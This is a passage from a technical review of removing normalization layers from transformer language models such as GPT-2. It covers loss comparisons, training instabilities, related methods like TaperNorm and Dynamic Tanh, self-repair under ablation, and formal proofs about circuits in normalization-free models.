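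Heimersheim's separate first-token constants and this penalty both deal with the long vector at the first position. The constants accommodate it until late in training, whereas the penalty trains the model away from producing it.

### Results from Small to XL

Baroni and colleagues compared each normalization-free model with the original and with a control fine-tuned for the same number of steps. They measured the loss on OpenWebText, The Pile and a filtered version of The Pile. The filter removed sequences containing tokens, such as tabs and other control characters, that occur in The Pile but not in a large sample of OpenWebText.

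| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| Small, control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| Small, without normalization | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium, original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| Medium, control | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| Medium, without normalization | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large, original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
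| Large, control | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| Large, without normalization | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
| XL, original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
| XL, control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| XL, without normalization | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, all four normalization-free models had lower loss than the originals, but only because they had trained on that dataset. Their loss was higher than the controls' by 0.067 for Small, 0.025 for Medium, 0.014 for Large and 0.025 for XL. A difference of 0.025 means that the model typically assigns about 2.5% less probability to the correct token.

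On the filtered Pile, the gap to the control was about 0.06 for Small and Medium, 0.009 for Large and 0.017 for XL. Removal therefore did not hurt performance more in the larger models, at least on familiar kinds of text, and may even have hurt it less. But the larger models also had lower learning rates, longer intervals between removal steps and a weaker penalty, so their size may not be the reason.

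The controls were trained without the auxiliary loss, so part of each gap could come from that loss rather than from removing normalization. The auxiliary loss gives training a second goal besides prediction. A control with normalization and the same auxiliary loss would separate the two effects. Results for GPT-2 Small suggest this is worth checking. On OpenWebText, Heimersheim's normalization-free version, trained without the auxiliary loss, was 0.025 to 0.034 worse than its controls, while the version trained with it was 0.067 worse. But Heimersheim's runs were three to four times as long, which could also explain the smaller gap.

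### A gap that longer training does not close

With additional fine-tuning, the normalization-free models and the controls both improved, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Baroni and colleagues had expected the gap to disappear. They conclude that normalization provides a small but lasting benefit.

The ablations in GPT-2 Small showed that losing the confidence neurons can't fully explain the gap. Attention and MLP layers also receive input vectors whose lengths vary more, which may make every layer's computation slightly harder.

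The extra training was still short compared with GPT-2's original training, which used normalization. The constant gap shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning doesn't compensate for the loss of normalization, but it doesn't show what a model could learn if it trained without normalization for much longer.

### Exploding gradients

In some training runs, the loss on a few inputs jumped so high that the model never recovered. The most common cause was *exploding gradients*. Training uses gradients to update each weight, and very large ones can ruin the model in a single update. Baroni and colleagues saw this mainly while removing normalization from the value inputs. The gradients sometimes grew over several steps and sometimes exploded in one.

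The danger comes partly from how normalization scales gradients. In the backward pass, a normalization layer divides the gradient at each position by $S$, the scale of the vector there, so positions with long vectors receive small gradients. A constant-scale layer divides by $\bar S$ everywhere. If the true scale at the first position is ten times the constant, the gradient there can be ten times as large as before the replacement. An update that lengthens the vectors in the residual stream also lengthens the inputs to later layers, which can make gradients larger still at the next step.

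The auxiliary loss reduces this risk by keeping the true scales close to the constants, but it did not prevent every failure. The conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the causes of the instability as an open question.

### Why the largest model fails on a few texts

The normalization-free XL has an average loss of 130 on The Pile, but its median is only 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. The range containing 99.9% of its losses extends up to 48.6, close to the original's 43.0.

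Baroni and colleagues traced the average loss to three sequences out of 10,000. One came from a court ruling, one began with Go code, and one contained a C++ file. In each, the problem began just after a line break, at a form feed, a tab or a second line break. The fine-tuning data contained none of these three combinations and lacked some of the individual tokens. Later in these sequences, the loss on single tokens reached the millions and stayed far above normal on the tokens that followed.

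By a rough calculation, three sequences are enough to raise the average loss from about 2.5 to 130. Over the 10.2 million tokens evaluated, that increase adds up to about 1.3 billion. Three sequences of about 1,000 tokens each would account for it if their loss averaged about 420,000 per token.

A loss of a million means the model gave some wrong token a logit about a million higher than the correct one. The original GPT-2 XL cannot produce such a gap, because its final normalization limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding. Its internal normalizations also stop an unusually long vector from producing ever longer ones. The normalization-free model has neither limit. The problem probably spreads to later tokens through attention, since a head that attends to the affected position copies a very long value vector.

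Too little training on tabs and form feeds caused the extreme failures only in combination with the missing normalization. The control XL model, which kept its normalization, was trained on the same data, and its loss on the full Pile was an ordinary 2.467.

Large may have a milder form of the same problem, since its gap to the control was 0.009 on the filtered Pile but 0.127 on the full version. The filtered Pile is a fair test of these models on the kinds of text they trained on, but it leaves out text that exposes a real weakness. Three bad sequences in 10,000 hardly matter for research on ordinary English, but the full Pile is the more relevant test for research on code, which is full of tabs and line breaks.

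### How the claim changed

In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues wrote in their abstract that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the September 2025 workshop version, they instead claimed that it is "not essential at inference" for comparable performance. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, further limits the claim to "these models" and adds "small" to the title.

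The experiments support the later wording better, because a model that can learn to work without normalization may still have used it before fine-tuning. Heimersheim notes that GPT-2 doesn't work at all with every scale frozen unless it is fine-tuned afterwards.

The original claim also extended to language modelling in general, whereas the largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters and came from 2019.

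### A model with sparse attention

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applied the method to a model the size of GPT-2 Small but with different nonlinear layers. The goal was to prove mathematically how parts of a model behave, using software that handles sums and comparisons much more easily than square roots and division. The model uses LeakyReLU neurons, whose response consists of two straight lines, and its attention replaces softmax with *sparsemax*, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

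Somani replaced all 25 normalization layers in sequence over the first 3,400 steps of a 5,000-step run, which covered about 1.3 billion tokens. The constants used in their place rose from about 0.03 in the early layers to 0.30 near the output, so a single constant for the whole model would not have worked. The final loss on OpenWebText was 3.2056, only 0.0087 higher than before the removal.

This increase in loss looks smaller than the one in the GPT-2 experiments, but Somani compared the finished model with its starting point, not with a control that had received the same additional training. That training alone would probably have lowered the loss, so the true increase from removing normalization is probably larger. The model improved on another dataset, WikiText-103, which Somani acknowledges may be partly due to the additional training. The result still shows that removal can work with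 an attention mechanism other than softmax.

The normalization-free model also had a lower loss than a model that avoided division by another method. Somani had trained that model from scratch with BandNorm, a substitute normalization layer made of simpler operations, and its loss was 0.184 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 trained in the same way. The normalization-free model's loss was 0.072 higher than that baseline's, and most of this difference came from sparsemax.

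Removing the final normalization makes one kind of proof particularly simple. Suppose the correct token's logit is higher than a rival's by a margin $m$, and their unembedding rows are $w_1$ and $w_2$. If every entry of the final stream changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin can shrink by no more than

$$\varepsilon\sum_j|w_{1,j}-w_{2,j}|$$

With a margin of 2 and a sum of 100, the correct token is certain to stay ahead as long as every entry changes by less than 0.02. With normalization, the change would also alter $S$, and a proof would have to account for both effects.

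Folding the constants into the weights should not change the model's predictions, but low-precision arithmetic can make it appear to. Somani first saw large differences between the folded and unfolded versions, caused by rounding in a 16-bit format. When Somani folded in 64-bit precision and compared the versions in 32-bit, every logit differed by less than 0.0001, and both versions always chose the same top token.

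### Models with RMSNorm

Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm. The algebra of removal is the same, and *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* provides evidence that such models can also lose their normalization. It introduces TaperNorm, a layer that changes gradually from RMSNorm to a constant scale during the model's original training:

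$$g\,\frac{x}{S}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma$$

The number $g$ is the same in every layer and starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm. After a short warm-up, the researchers set $c$ to the constant that makes the two terms agree most closely and copy the gain $\gamma$ to $\tilde\gamma$. They then lower $g$ smoothly to 0 over the rest of training, which gradually removes the division by $S$ from all layers at the same time.

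Heimersheim had briefly tried a similar mixture for single layers. TaperNorm's success suggests that normalization layers don't have to be removed one by one, as long as the model has enough time to adapt.

The researchers trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories:

| Parameters | RMSNorm | Internal normalization removed | All normalization removed |
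|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

The table shows average losses over six training runs. Removing all normalization raised the average loss by 0.039 in the smallest model and 0.010 in the largest. Because all these models had the same training recipe, this is better evidence than the GPT-2 results that the increase shrinks with model size, though only for tiny models and simple text. The models without any normalization were also less reliable. One of their six runs with 9 million parameters ended with an unusually high loss, and the average in the table excludes it.

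The final normalization needed a replacement because it prevents the length of the final stream from affecting the logits. Without it, training can lower the loss by making the stream longer once the correct token has the highest logit, because the added length increases that token's lead. For example, if the correct token leads the only other plausible token by 3 logits, doubling the stream's length doubles the lead to 6 and reduces the loss from 0.049 to 0.002, although the model has learned nothing new about the text.

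In the TinyStories models without a final normalization, the logits grew rapidly during training. A penalty like the one Baroni and colleagues used, but with a target fixed at the end of the warm-up, largely stopped the growth. The penalty therefore not only evens out the scales but also discourages the model from making its predictions more confident merely by lengthening its vectors.

None of these studies removed normalization from a pretrained Llama or Qwen model. The ICLR slides include the question of whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)", which suggests that the researchers also tried it on Pythia, which uses LayerNorm. In newer models, the massive activations at the first position could be a greater obstacle than RMSNorm itself. Training would have to shrink that position's vector without losing the attention sinks that depend on it.

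## Whether findings in normalization-free models carry over to ordinary ones

Baroni and colleagues mention two possible uses for a normalization-free GPT-2. Researchers can study it as a working language model in its own right, one that is easier to analyze, or they can use it as a stand-in for the GPT-2 it came from, assuming that what they find in the copy holds in the original.

Studying a normalization-free model for its own sake doesn't require it to resemble the ordinary one. Heimersheim expected leading models to keep their normalization layers, but argued that understanding any capable language model, even GPT-2 Small, would be a major success. Insights that transfer to larger models with normalization "would be a bonus". Baroni and colleagues consider the two models' internals similar enough to use one to learn about the other, but they advise caution because the "similarity is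 not exact".

### How similar the copies are

The same three confidence neurons rank highest in GPT-2 Medium and in its normalization-free copy, but they affect predictions only in the original. The ranking uses only weights, which brief fine-tuning hardly changes, so finding the same neurons is weak evidence that the two models compute in the same way. A researcher who ablated these neurons only in the copy would wrongly conclude that they do nothing in GPT-2 Medium.

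The copy also lacks the long vector at the first position, has fewer attention sinks and makes overconfident predictions. But attribution patching on the two-name task gave very similar results across layers in GPT-2 Small and both of its fine-tuned copies. This is better evidence that the models work similarly inside, but it covers only one task in the smallest model.

Explaining such differences requires the ordinarily fine-tuned control, which showed, for example, that fine-tuning alone had already weakened the confidence neurons. But when a normalization-free model is used as a stand-in for an ordinary one, the cause of a mismatch doesn't matter, because the finding fails to transfer either way.

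### What remains in the weights

Replacing every scale with a constant removes the coupling through $S$. An ablation then affects a later component only if that component reads the ablated output or something else that changed as a result.

Most of the self-repair measured on the two-name task seems to be of this kind. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that the suppressing heads subtract 0.41 logits from the correct name's lead in an ordinary run, and that removing ten retrieval heads restored most of that. This suppression doesn't require a shared scale. If the normalization-free XL were otherwise identical, it would lose only normalization's share of the repair, about 14%.

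*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives another reason to expect self-repair to survive, because the weights partly predict how strongly later units compensate. For each later unit, the researchers calculated the cosine between the core neuron's output vector and the unit's input weights, and compared it with the cosines of 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Better-aligned units responded more strongly to changes in the core, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 81 units. Alignment predicted a unit's ordinary contribution about as well, so it doesn't isolate compensation. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the two-name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded nearly linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. Brief fine-tuning would probably leave most of these connections in place.

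A separate question is whether fine-tuning makes the weights do the repair that normalization used to do. The training doesn't directly reward this, because the model never has to predict text with a head missing. The weights adapt to a constant divisor on ordinary text, mainly by making the length of the residual stream vary less.

Further training can move a computation to other components without changing the output. Somani replaced attention heads with short programs in a model of about 8,000 parameters and then trained it further. The model gave correct answers again, but it had learned to work around the programs. A low loss after fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that the same components still perform the same computations.

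Somani's larger model, which has sparsemax attention and no normalization, provides direct evidence that redundancy can occur without a shared scale. The model had to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. The circuit selected for this task included two heads, but zeroing both left 1,256 of 1,280 decisions correct. Zeroing the entire circuit left 710 correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing.

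This result doesn't show how much repair normalization would have added, because Somani didn't run the same test on a version with normalization. The test also counts decisions instead of measuring logits. A final normalization hardly ever changes which of two tokens has the higher logit, so the count would miss almost all of the normalization's effect.

### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured self-repair in a normalization-free GPT-2. When Baroni and colleagues tested direct effects, they subtracted each head's output only from the final stream, so later layers had no chance to respond. The models are public, and the experiment would need the same heads, tokens and ablations in the original, the control and the normalization-free model:

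1. For each head, select the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effect, as Rushing and Nanda did, but average that effect over the three models. Selecting tokens in the original alone would favour those on which its effect happens to be unusually large, so the effect would seem to shrink in the other two.
2. Ablate the head in each model, using the same replacement texts for resampling, and repeat the test with mean and zero ablation.
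3. Divide the self-repair into the changes in later heads, the changes in later MLP layers and the part due to the final normalization, which is zero in the normalization-free model.
4. Repeat the ablations in the original and the control with the internal scales frozen, then the final scale, then both.

The normalization-free models are more confident, so their logits may be further apart. The models would be easier to compare if the repair were reported as a share of the direct effect as well as in logits. A second control, trained with normalization and the auxiliary loss, would show whether that loss changed the result.

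Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 in all three models. In the control, later components restore 0.3 and the final normalization restores another 0.3. The normalization-free model could then give several results:

| Self-repair in the normalization-free model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | The removal took away only the final normalization's part |
| 0.6 | Later components compensate more than before |
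| 0.1 | Later components had relied on internal rescaling, or the removal weakened their response |

The frozen runs would help separate the two explanations in the last row. If the control's later components also restore only 0.1 when its internal scales are frozen, internal rescaling had supplied the other 0.2. If they still restore 0.3, the removal procedure probably changed how later components respond.

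The backup heads in GPT-2 Small would make a good first test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched for them by removing the three name movers, and its search ranked a backup head above another head about 94% of the time. That figure fell to about 40% when it removed other groups of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any comparable damage. Repeating the search in the normalization-free copy would show whether the same heads still act as backups.

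### Training without normalization from the start

Researchers can also build models without normalization from the start. According to Baroni and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021, and Nabeshima did it for toy language models in 2024. Because such models were not derived from a model with normalization, findings about them carry over only if models with normalization learn similar solutions.

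*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) compared single-layer transformers with and without normalization. In one task, the model added 7 to a three-digit number, digit by digit. Some models had an ordinary MLP layer, and others had a *mixture of experts*, which splits the layer into four smaller ones and sends each token to one of them. In the models without normalization, removing the MLP layer left 11.9% of the digits correct, while removing the mixture of experts left 44.3% correct. The attention heads apparently did more of the computation in the models with a mixture of experts.

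The same patterns appeared with RMSNorm, but the differences between designs were smaller. Rescaling after the ablation can't explain the smaller difference when the MLP layer is missing, because only a final normalization could follow that layer. RMSNorm there would multiply all the logits at a position by the same positive number, which doesn't change the predicted digit. The models with RMSNorm must therefore have learned to divide the work differently.

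Baroni and colleagues expect training without normalization to work only for small models. One reason is that errors in vector length can compound with depth. If an error grew by 5% at each internal normalization, it would be multiplied by 3.2 in GPT-2 Small and by about 2,500 in a model with 80 blocks.

The final normalization also affects training stability. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports that in small models trained on TinyStories, gradient sizes fell into two groups, depending on whether a model kept its final normalization. A penalty on the final scale largely closed the gap between the groups.

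### Dynamic Tanh and its successors

Another approach replaces normalization with a function that works on each entry of the vector separately. Zhu and colleagues introduced *Dynamic Tanh* (DyT) in 2025:

$$\text{DyT}(x)=\tanh(\alpha x)\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely features interact in toy language models, summarizes the motivation for using tanh, which is that plotting the outputs of trained LayerNorm layers against their inputs often gives a similar S-shaped curve, especially in deeper layers. The earlier example of RMSNorm on two entries levels off in the same way.

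DyT has no scale shared across entries. Suppose the stream is (0.5, 2) and one component added (0, 1) to it. Removing that component leaves (0.5, 1). With RMSNorm and no gain, the first output entry rises from 0.34 to 0.63, although the component added nothing to that entry. With DyT's tanh and $\alpha=1$, the first entry stays at 0.46 and only the second changes, from 0.96 to 0.76.

Components that write to the same entry still affect one another. Removing the component halved the second entry's input from 2 to 1, but the output fell by only 21% because tanh had nearly levelled off, so an ablation would still understate what the component supplied. Most components write to many entries, so most pairs can interact in this way. A single scale ratio can't correct for this, since each entry changes by its own factor. Baroni and colleagues, who use linear constant-scale layers, make a similar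 objection to DyT, describing it as a nonlinear function whose role researchers don't yet understand.

It is less clear how well these functions work in large language models. *SCALAR* reports that the transformers with DyT matched or exceeded their normalized counterparts, but Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, call DyT fragile in deep networks. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a search for a better function, which led to Derf. Derf applies another S-shaped curve, $\text{erf}(\alpha x+s)$, and outperformed LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences, among other domains. The paper attributes most of this gain to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data. Those results don't establish how well Derf would perform in a large language model.

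Byun and colleagues tried to make tanh more stable in language models by limiting its inputs with statistics calculated from the data. Their method calculates exact statistics once per block and replaces the second normalization with an approximation that takes less computation. Compared with RMSNorm, training was 1.6% faster and text generation 1.77% faster on average. But if the limit depends on the whole input vector, the components share a quantity again, and part of the added stability would come from restoring some of the coupling that DyT removes.

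### Proofs about circuits

The division is a more basic obstacle to proving claims about *circuits*, small sets of components that carry out a task. Somani wanted to prove such claims with a solver, a program that either proves a claim for every case in a stated set or finds a counterexample. LayerNorm's square root and division make these proofs hard.

Somani first tried BandNorm, the substitute layer built from simpler operations. It consists of several linear pieces, and the proof method follows only one of them. If a small change to the final stream could move the calculation onto another piece, the solver returns "unknown". In one retrained small model, this happened for 64 of the 128 inputs in each of two tasks, even when no entry in the stream could change by more than 0.001. For a matched normalization-free model, the method gave complete proofs for changes up to 0.01. On the quotation-mark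 task, the proofs also needed about 66,000 constraints per connection in the circuit instead of 113,000. These improvements are relative to BandNorm, not to LayerNorm.

Removing normalization did not make every circuit small. In a normalization-free model the size of GPT-2, a circuit of 17 connections produced the correct quotation mark on 511 of 512 new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, only a circuit that included all 144 attention heads scored 512 out of 512.

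Attention was another obstacle at this size, because it multiplies queries by keys. Somani therefore replaced the attention patterns of the two selected heads with fixed programs and adjusted only those heads' value and output weights. One of the heads turned out to be unnecessary, so the final circuit runs from the embedding through the first MLP layer and the other head to the logits. In about 67 seconds, the software proved that the circuit chooses the correct quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in the stated set. It also proved that the choice stays the same even if every entry of the final stream changes by up to 0.01.

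Somani doesn't claim that the original model solves the task this way. The proof covers the modified circuit on those prompts, and a counterexample exists outside them. Someone who needs the guarantee would have to use the modified circuit itself, so its resemblance to an ordinary GPT-2 doesn't matter for this purpose.
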